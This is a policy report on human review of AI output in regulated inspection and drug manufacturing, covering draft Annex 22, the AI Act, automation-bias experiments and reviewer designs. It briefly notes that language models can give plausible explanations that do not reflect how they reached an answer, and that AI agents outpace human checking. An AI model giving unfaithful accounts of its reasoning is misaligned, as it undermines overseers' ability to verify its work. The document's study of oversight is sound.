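Under this draft, Purolea's use of AI would probably have been unacceptable even with careful review, because an error in a specification can directly affect the product. The FDA would allow the same use if the quality unit cleared the result. The draft leaves some doubt, though, about documents that a person must approve. A manufacturer could argue that AI has no direct impact if an employee checks its output before it reaches production. Whether the ban applied would then depend on how carefully that employee checked.

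Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, gives several reasons why language models fit the draft's controls badly:

- The draft requires manufacturers to test a model on data it has never seen. They can't usually prove this for a language model because they don't know what text its developer trained it on.
- It calls for a record of the features that led to a decision. A language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.
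- It suggests that a model should mark an uncertain result as "undecided". A language model can assign a high probability to a false sentence.
- It puts models under change control, so that the manufacturer assesses every change before use. A company that runs a model on its own servers may alter it without the manufacturer noticing.

#### A trade between testing and review

The draft lets a manufacturer do less testing of a model that advises a human operator if the manufacturer puts more controls on the operator. The description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibility. The manufacturer should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. The operator may have to review or test every output, depending on the risk and how well the manufacturer has tested the model.

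This is more demanding than the FDA's requirement that somebody clear the output, because the manufacturer must also pay attention to how well that person performs. But review can replace testing only if reviewers catch the errors that testing would have prevented. Suppose thorough testing and correction would cut a model's error rate from 5% to 1%. To match that with the uncorrected model, a reviewer would have to catch 80% of its errors without adding any. If the reviewer caught 46%, as Bertović's trainees did with flaw reports, the error rate would be 2.7%. Qualified staff may do much better, but the manufacturer would have to check whether they do.

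Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how often its staff make mistakes now. Drapeau thinks most organisations have never measured this. If he is right, the clause could do some good before firms adopt any AI, because they would have to measure how well people do the checking.

#### The draft's uncertain future

The ban on generative AI may not last. According to EMA's event page *Good manufacturing practice*, responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing such models in drug manufacturing. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert evidence on possible safeguards. It asked what human oversight would still be necessary if software filtered or blocked bad output, and whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for AI regardless of the safeguards and oversight.

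EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the European Commission a final text of Annex 22. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026 and that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments.

### Why a document is harder to check than an alarm

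When an alarm goes off at an airport checkpoint, the screener has one question to answer about one part of an image, and a colleague can usually answer it by opening the bag. But someone reviewing a long document has many questions to answer and no indication of which matter most.

Suppose an AI-written procedure contains 200 statements and the AI gets 99% of them right. If errors occur independently, only about 13% of such procedures will be free of mistakes (0.99²⁰⁰). A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and adds none would raise this to about 67%, so about one in three approved procedures would still contain a mistake. Errors may instead cluster in a few documents, which would leave more of the others free of mistakes. Even at one minute per statement, a full check would take three hours and 20 minutes, and a reviewer with half an hour could check only 30 statements.

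Missing content is even harder to catch because, unlike a stated temperature, a missing step gives the reviewer nothing to check against a source. Participants in Sandia's letter-search experiments had the same difficulty with unmarked targets, though they at least knew what to look for. To find what a procedure leaves out, the reviewer may need to compare it with an independent list of legal requirements. A list written by the same AI would be little help because it could leave out the same things.

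Some errors show up only when reviewers compare many documents. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that used AI to rate the risk of *deviations*, or departures from the normal manufacturing process. Each rating looked plausible, and the quality team approved it. When the team later compared sites, it found that the AI had always rated one site's deviations medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave lower ratings to deviations that lacked familiar words such as "sterile", and some of them should have been rated high.

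This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, without figures, but the mechanism is plausible. More careful reading of individual reports might have caught some of the wrong ratings, but it was comparing the sites that revealed the cause. The client now requires a formal assessment before using the tool at a site whose data the model was not trained on. Draft Annex 22 would similarly require manufacturers to consider differences between sites when they test a model and to check that new data still resemble the test data.

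#### Slow review at a nuclear regulator

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) considers whether more time for each decision would solve the problem in nuclear regulation. Specialists there review long analyses of how a plant might fail and how likely each failure is. A technical review can last months and a licensing case years, while a pilot or a missile operator may have seconds.

Stein sees advantages in slow review. Staff have time to think, several people examine the same submission, and written reasons let others challenge a decision. But each of these can weaken when AI does part of the work. Reviewers may stop checking a tool that has been right for two years, or lose the skill to check it because they no longer do the analysis themselves. Written reasons do little good if reviewers copy them from the AI. When several people review the same document, each may assume another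 has checked the AI's part.

Some experimental evidence supports the last of these concerns. Stein cites a study in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. German breast screening avoids some of this danger because two radiologists read each scan independently. A second signature on a drug record offers less protection if the second person knows that a colleague has already approved it.

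Stein also reports a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states who diagnosed patients from case descriptions. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could have been due to chance. An AI-drafted record that includes reasons may therefore be little safer than one that doesn't. But diagnosing patients is very different from checking a 50-page procedure.

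There is very little measured evidence on how well people review AI-written compliance documents. Stein presents no new data and acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited because regulators have barely begun to use AI in this way. The medical, aviation and military studies behind his argument mostly concern quick decisions. Neither the FDA's letter nor draft Annex 22 gives the share of errors that quality staff catch, so these sources don't show whether a typical drug reviewer would catch most of an AI's mistakes or only a few. Bertović's trainees had a short list of flaws to review with the original images beside it, which was probably easier than checking a procedure against every rule that applies to it.

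### What general European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to many industries, but its strictest duties cover only *high-risk* systems. Under Article 14, the developer of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

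The EU has postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Systems already in use may have longer. According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply.

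Most inspection tools are not on the list of high-risk uses. The list covers fields such as law enforcement and migration but has no general category for inspection. The following classifications are likely rather than certain, because much depends on a system's exact purpose:

| Use of AI | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking restaurants for hygiene inspections | Not high-risk |
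| Drafting procedures for a drug factory | Not high-risk, though drug manufacturing rules apply |
| Deciding what public help an unemployed person can get | High-risk if it determines access to essential benefits or services |
| Reading mammograms | High-risk where medical-device law requires an outside assessment |
| Marking threats in airport X-ray images | Mainly governed by aviation security law, which must take the Act's requirements into account |

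In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offered a non-exhaustive set of practical examples. The Act also exempts some systems in the listed fields if they don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they only prepare material for a person to assess. This exemption is easy to misuse, because if officials approve almost everything a system prepares, it influences their decisions a great deal, however its developer describes it.

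#### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Data-protection law addresses the same problem by protecting the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can't avoid this by adding a token approval. Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

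In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and the company argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judgment weakens the defence that a computer only advises, because the test is how much influence the result has.

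The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced into UK law a test of whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". Earlier AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, explains what this might require. Reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to reject it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

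This is a sensible way to use a high agreement rate. The rate proves nothing by itself, but it gives a regulator reason to ask for evidence that reviewers really assessed the recommendations. Polish job centres would have struggled to provide any. Drug factories will rarely face this test, because their specifications and batch records are not decisions about individuals.

### Can a duty to review do harm?

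Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that laws like these can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies and found that they generally rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests people often can't. An agency can then adopt a flawed system, point to the official who signs off on its results, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The managers who bought the system and the company that built it escape much of the responsibility.

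Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human review works. Green would then let the public or its representatives examine that case before the agency goes ahead.

His claim about human ability is too general for some of the cases above. Allegheny's call screeners found many families whose scores were too low, and radiologists in PRAIM acted on alerts that led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But these cases support his remedy, since nobody could have known how the reviewers would perform without measuring it. The duty to review also gave the FDA a clear legal basis for acting against Purolea, a firm that had trusted AI too much, and Green's argument can obscure this benefit.

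In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) ask who should address automation bias. Article 14 places the duty mainly on the developer, who must enable reviewers to be aware of it. But the employer may cause much of the bias, since it decides how many files a reviewer gets each day and how managers react when she disagrees with the system. Regulators would also find it difficult to verify awareness, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still show it. Similarly, in the aviation research Stein describes, training that exposes pilots to deliberate automation failures works better than warning them that failures can happen, though neither removes the bias.

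Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the Act should draw on current research on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. For a drug maker, direct regulation would focus less on whether staff had taken an AI course and more on whether they had the time, knowledge and sources to check what the AI wrote.

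There is a case for requiring a reviewer to sign even if reviewers miss many errors. Drapeau argues that a firm can divide work between a person and a model but cannot divide accountability. Somebody must have the power to stop a bad batch, and regulators need somebody to answer for releasing it. A contract with an AI company would not change that, because the FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer and holds the manufacturer responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of any agreement between them.

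Personal responsibility may also make people more careful. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while a duty to follow procedure did not have the same effect. But accountability can instead encourage approval if the signatory expects more trouble for rejecting the AI's output than for approving it, as many Polish clerks did. A firm that wants independent judgement has to protect the person who delays a batch because she doubts an AI-written record.

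The signature can therefore show who is responsible, but the drug maker needs other evidence that this person can find errors. Drapeau compares the problem to sterile drug manufacturing, in which staff rehearse the whole process with a substance that would reveal contamination. A rehearsal can fail because of the equipment or because of how someone handled it, so the result applies to the people and the equipment together. He proposes approving a reviewer only for a particular AI system, version and task, after she has shown she can detect specific errors such as an invented reference or an altered fact. If the AI company updates its model, that approval may no longer be valid, so the drug maker needs to hear about the update in time to test her again.

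## What made review work or fail across the cases

The evidence on drug manufacturing does not show how many AI errors reviewers catch. In the other six cases, researchers measured some result of the review, but the evidence varies in quality, from a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women to patchy statistics from Polish job centres.

| Case | Reviewer's task | Independent information | Alarm quality | Feedback on errors | Measured result | Strength of design |
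|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, Boston | Choose which kitchens to visit | Local knowledge | Algorithms' picks had about twice the violations of inspectors' own | None on skipped sites | Overrides found fewer violations | Moderate: field pilot, but no results for skipped sites |
| Airport baggage | Judge explosives alarms and search the rest of the image | None until someone opens the bag | Far below 1% correct for real bombs, 25–60% in experiments | Immediate, but only on test images | Screeners cleared 54% of true alarms on devices inside bags | Good: experiments with professionals, on simulated work |
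| Flaw detection and safeguards | Check a flaw report or marked images | None beyond the images | Most marks correct in the flaw report | None in the main tests | Trainees caught 46% of planted errors | Moderate: experiments, mostly with trainees and volunteers |
| Breast screening | Decide whom to recall | Often a second reader | About 7% of women with the top score had cancer | Missed cancers, months or years later | 29% more cancers found, with almost no extra false alarms | Strong: a large randomised trial and a larger observational study |
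| Child-protection calls, Allegheny | Decide which families to investigate | The call and the county's records | Unknown, apart from a known fault | Some, from investigations | Screeners reversed 43% of mistaken labels and 34% of correct ones | Moderate: accidental errors in real work |
| Job centres, Poland | Accept or change a profile | An interview, mostly already in the score | Unknown | Almost none | Clerks changed just under 1% of profiles | Weak: incomplete statistics and interviews |
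| Drug manufacturing | Approve AI-written documents | The rules, if the reviewer knows them | Unknown | Official inspections, after the event | No error-catch rate | Weak: one enforcement case |

Any two of these cases differ in several ways, so comparing them can suggest why review worked or failed but can't prove it. Experiments can isolate a single cause, though many used volunteers or artificial tasks.

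### Two opposite failures

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or reverse a correct one. Three of the cases provide both rates:

| Recommendation | Wrong ones reversed | Correct ones reversed | Ratio | Ratio needed if both mistakes cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives alarm on a device inside a bag | 92% | 54% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Mandatory label on a call in Allegheny | 43% | 34% | 1.3 | Unknown |
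| Flaw listed in a software report | 47% | about 1% | roughly 50 | 16.5 |
| Size of a flaw in the same report | 52% | 11% | just under 5 | 15.5 |

The trainees who checked flaw reports appear twice because they judged flaws and their sizes separately. The three groups of reviewers differed proportionally much more in how often they reversed correct recommendations than in how often they caught wrong ones. A trainee could zoom in on a listed flaw and confirm it was there, but a screener often couldn't tell from the image whether a lump was explosive. In Allegheny, a call screener might also have had a good reason to reject a correct label, because the caller had described nothing serious.

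Boston's inspectors probably failed mostly by reversing good recommendations, and Polish clerks by accepting bad ones. Neither can be confirmed, because nobody inspected the skipped restaurants or checked the profiles.

Even with an answer key, it can be hard to tell how often AI advice helps reviewers and how often it harms them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images before and after seeing an AI system's output. By the original answers, the output led them to correct 184 wrong decisions and change 59 right ones to wrong. When the researchers used an independent standard and kept only the 27 unambiguous images, the output helped 61 times and harmed 40 times, and the gain in accuracy fell from 4.9 percentage points to 1.5. Some of the difference may come from dropping the ambiguous images. But an agency that scores its reviewers against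 old records also risks overstating the benefit of AI advice, especially if its AI system learned from those records.

### People with AI against the better of the two

The broadest view of how people perform with AI comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

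| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involved creating content | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI did better alone | −0.54 |

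AI usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better still by using either the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. This test is strict, perhaps slightly too strict, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. The gain in creative tasks was clearly different from the loss in decision tasks, but not clearly different from zero.

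In one of the experiments, people did several tasks with the same screen layout and an AI system that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

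Two of the cases fit this explanation. Boston's algorithms predicted violations better than the inspectors did, and the overrides made the results worse. Airport screeners were good at recognising complete bombs in ordinary bags, and found at least 90% of them with a machine that marked only 75%. The breast screening trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it, so they correspond to the +0.64 in the table. They don't contradict the meta-analysis, because they don't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

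The loss seemed to be fading for a time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But in October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covered only generative AI and again found a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because few of the studies tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

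In the update, results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, as they did in MASAI, where software sorted scans and radiologists then read them. That finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The results for creative tasks also give a drug maker little reassurance, because those experiments measured the quality of what people produced with AI, and a well-written procedure can still omit a legal requirement.

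### Independent information

The cases suggest that independent information helps some reviewers but is neither necessary nor enough for review to work. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the family's records, and they were good at finding families whose scores were too low. Boston's inspectors also knew things that the algorithms didn't, but they made worse choices than the algorithms. The bail judges could all hear from lawyers, but only about a tenth did better than the algorithm. Radiologists caught some of the AI's mistakes even though they looked at much the same images.

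Successful review may depend more on what the reviewer can work out from the evidence. The strongest support for this comes from a single airport experiment, in which the same screeners found most complete bombs but dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants recruited online. The participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports, but the researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Each screen showed the original table and the rules for deciding which figures counted.

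Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules, although the rules were on the screen. There were ten tables in all, so one confusing table could have affected these rates considerably. Still, a quality reviewer could plausibly compare every number in a drug procedure with its source and miss a step that the law requires.

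### Rare errors and false alarms

Experiments give good evidence that people are more likely to miss a system's errors when those errors are rarer. In Sandia's letter searches, participants overlooked more mistakes when the simulated model was more accurate. Research on searching for rare targets also supports this.

But reviewers also miss frequent errors. Almost a fifth of the task in Bertović's experiment involved software errors, and her trainees still caught fewer than half. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the AI was wrong about nearly half the cases, and experienced readers found only 39% of the cancers it missed. A few early mistakes may not make people more careful either. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and this had no clear effect on how they handled the remaining seven.

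When positive predictive value is low, people make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct alarms. In an experiment by Hügli and colleagues, screeners acted on a smaller share of alarms when fewer of them were correct. MASAI's radiologists behaved similarly. They recalled 39% of the women whose scans the AI had labelled extra high risk, and at least 28% of the women with that label had cancer.

PRAIM's radiologists accepted nearly half of the safety-net alerts, although few led to a cancer diagnosis. They could re-examine the marked area, and a consensus conference still had to decide on any recall. People may therefore tolerate many false alarms if checking one is easy and acting on it does little harm. This inference rests only on a comparison between cases, and radiologists differ from baggage screeners in many other ways.

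### Workload

Polish clerks gave lack of time as the main reason for accepting the computer's profiles. That is plausible, but people may find it easier to blame their workload than to admit that they feared their supervisors. Latscha and colleagues' airport data offer some support for the clerks' explanation, but the effect of a heavier workload was small and the airport had not assigned workloads at random.

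Review can be more than a formality even at high volume. PRAIM's radiologists spent well under a minute on each scan that the AI had tagged as normal, and still questioned some of them. An experienced radiologist can examine a mammogram in that time, but nobody can check a long drug procedure that quickly.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents make this problem worse. Agents repeatedly ask their users for permission to continue, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agents also produce plans, records and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. The position paper draws on other people's research and on users' reports but doesn't itself test workload.

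The annotation experiment gives mixed evidence on whether spending more time improves review. Time spent was not correlated with accuracy in the raw data. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also reversed more correct suggestions. Participants chose their own pace, so taking longer may not have caused these differences. None of the seven cases varied workload at random, and the evidence that workload affects review comes mainly from comparisons and reviewers' own accounts.

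### Effort and penalties for disagreeing

Beck and colleagues randomly varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Some participants had to enter the correct figure, while others only had to mark the suggestion as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. The paper's abstract and the *International AI Safety Report* both emphasise this result.

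However, the extra work also stopped people from reversing correct suggestions. Overall accuracy was 68% when participants had to supply the figure and 66% when they didn't, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. Because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong and three were correct, accuracy could hold steady only if the share of correct suggestions that people reversed fell by more than the share of wrong ones they caught.

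If the same changes occurred with a system that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would rise because the system would make many more correct suggestions to protect, but more of its few errors would also get through. Extra effort could therefore be useful when it discourages screeners from cancelling explosives alarms, but it could be dangerous when it discourages inspectors from visiting a restaurant that the system rates as safe.

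The experiment tested the effect of a small amount of typing, so it doesn't show how reviewers respond to a supervisor's anger. The evidence that penalties matter comes mainly from Polish clerks, who feared repercussions. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a label but still rejected many, so managers' reactions may matter more than the formal procedure.

It is also uncertain how far results from online workers apply to inspectors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks like those in their jobs. It suggests that many participants in other studies had little reason to check the AI carefully. That may be true, but the experienced British mammogram readers were also doing a familiar task and still missed many more cancers when the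 AI had missed them.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance in the annotation experiment better than age or other demographic characteristics. Sceptical participants caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, but they also reversed more correct suggestions. These reversals lowered their accuracy only a little because over half of the suggestions were wrong, so their advantage might disappear with a more reliable system. Fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude questions, and the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random.

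### Feedback

Reviewers who never learn which decisions were wrong can't easily work out when to trust a system. The Boston and Polish cases fit the idea that missing feedback weakens review, but both also had other problems.

Airport screeners get immediate feedback from hidden test images, yet in experiments they still dismissed many true alarms. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the test images measured how well screeners search without an explosives detection system, so screeners could hardly learn from the feedback which alarms to believe. The experiments therefore don't show that feedback is useless.

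*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study consisted of one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies gave some or all participants the right answer after each case. People working with AI did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone when they got this feedback (*g* = +0.12), and slightly worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the estimated probability that feedback went with better results was 84%.

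The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice. The effect was then +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may help only if people can find out whether it led to a correct answer. But explanations with feedback accounted for just 24 of the 370 comparisons, and none of the studies varied feedback at random. The best experimental evidence among the cases comes from the small Finnish study of flaw inspectors, who worked without AI.

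### Responsibility

At Purolea, nobody seems to have taken responsibility for checking what the AI agents wrote. Polish clerks risked blame mainly for the profiles they changed. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that medical experts may feel a similar pressure. An expert who wrongly overrules an AI system has to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem less risky.

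Unclear responsibility is different from shared responsibility. German radiologists share decisions with colleagues at a consensus conference, and Allegheny's screeners share some with supervisors. Reviewers in both groups often disagreed with the computer. The important factor may be that someone in each group had both the information and the authority to reject its recommendation.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that companies tell users of AI agents to check the output and prevent harm, but give them few tools for doing so. Making a reviewer responsible for errors she has no means of finding would shift the blame to her without preventing the errors.

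Stein cites experiments outside inspection in which personal accountability reduced errors. In the annotation experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no clear difference. It was a much weaker incentive than the fear of losing a job or letting an unsafe drug reach patients. Unclear responsibility is a plausible explanation for the Polish and Purolea cases, but the evidence for it is almost entirely comparison and testimony.

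### Loss of skill

People who use AI for long enough may also lose the ability to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study's design and results.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. A study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The confidence interval for the fall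 was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Any harm may therefore have been limited to less serious growths, though advanced adenomas were too rare to rule out a modest effect on them.

Differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, but that should have raised detection, since men were more likely to have adenomas. The drop remained clear after adjusting for recorded differences, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

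Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors may have been tired or rushed, or other changes in the clinics may have affected them. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months.

The doctors might have changed their habits without losing any skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with reliable AI may spend less effort looking for growths and more on other parts of the examination. That would help while the software was on but leave them less prepared when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate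 hypotheses and that better trials would have to establish whether the effect was real.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but they also gained practice and saw somewhat different patients, and the adjusted figures showed no clear change.

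The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the Polish result could reflect a temporary habit. The Norwegian trial also excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, where a change might have been easier to see. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, likewise treats that study's results as reassuring. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in that study had three years to improve for other reasons.

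None of this is direct evidence about inspectors. Colonoscopy is most like searching X-ray or ultrasound images, where an inspector might also start to wait for the software's marks. It is much less like choosing which restaurants to inspect or approving a drug procedure. The Polish and Norwegian studies measured how well doctors worked with the AI switched off, not whether they became worse at noticing its mistakes. An inspector who occasionally works without AI could keep the ability to do so and still become too willing to accept its recommendations.

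## Designs that keep reviewers attentive

An agency can try to stop reviewers from accepting AI recommendations too readily by changing what appears on the screen, which cases reach a person, or how managers organise the work. Researchers have tested many of the screen designs, though mostly on volunteers. The case for the organisational designs rests mainly on argument.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

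Software can require reviewers to record their own judgement before it shows them a recommendation. This is meant to prevent *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. Public agencies usually show the recommendation first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates how likely prison inmates are to reoffend. Officials see the rating before they confirm or change it, so they never have to form their own opinion. They disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Most of those high-risk ratings may still have been reasonable, because a person can pose a high risk and never reoffend.

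Agudo and colleagues simulated this process in two experiments. In the first, 150 Spanish adults read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. In both experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before judging.

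Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the idea on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image, and eight saw them only after giving provisional answers.

| | AI's answers shown at once | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
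| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

*For the findings on which radiologists are least likely to disagree with one another.

Average times were almost identical (191 and 189 seconds), so the extra step added little time. When radiologists decided first, their accuracy was about 4 points higher if the AI was wrong and 2 points lower if it was right. With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the design raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time.

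The radiologists who decided first also made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of those that differed from the AI's. They may have been reluctant to reopen work they had finished. An agency that has reviewers decide first could therefore prevent anchoring but lose much of the AI's benefit. PRAIM's delayed alert reduced this problem by interrupting radiologists only when they had cleared a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

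Anchoring hardly affected findings that needed urgent treatment. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they made their own decision first. Professionals may already take more care when the stakes are high, in which case having them decide first would help less with serious findings than with minor ones.

### Prompts and delays that force reflection

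A *cognitive forcing function* is a device that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think a decision through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples from medicine and aviation, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three versions for AI advice:

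- The person decides first, then sees the AI's suggestion and can change her answer.
- The suggestion appears after a 30-second wait.
- The suggestion appears only if the person clicks a button.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. For comparison, some participants had no AI, and others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately.

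| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions but did not improve overall accuracy, and they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Judging from the figures, people did slightly worse when the AI was right, picking the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals with forcing and 72% without it. If the same rates held for a system that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 points. That drop might be due to chance, and an inspection agency might accept it to catch more dangerous errors.

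The three forcing designs did about equally well, so an agency could start with whichever is cheapest. Delaying the recommendation differs from delaying the approval button, because people had only the photograph to think about during the 30-second wait, while a reviewer waiting for a button to unlock already knows the AI's answer.

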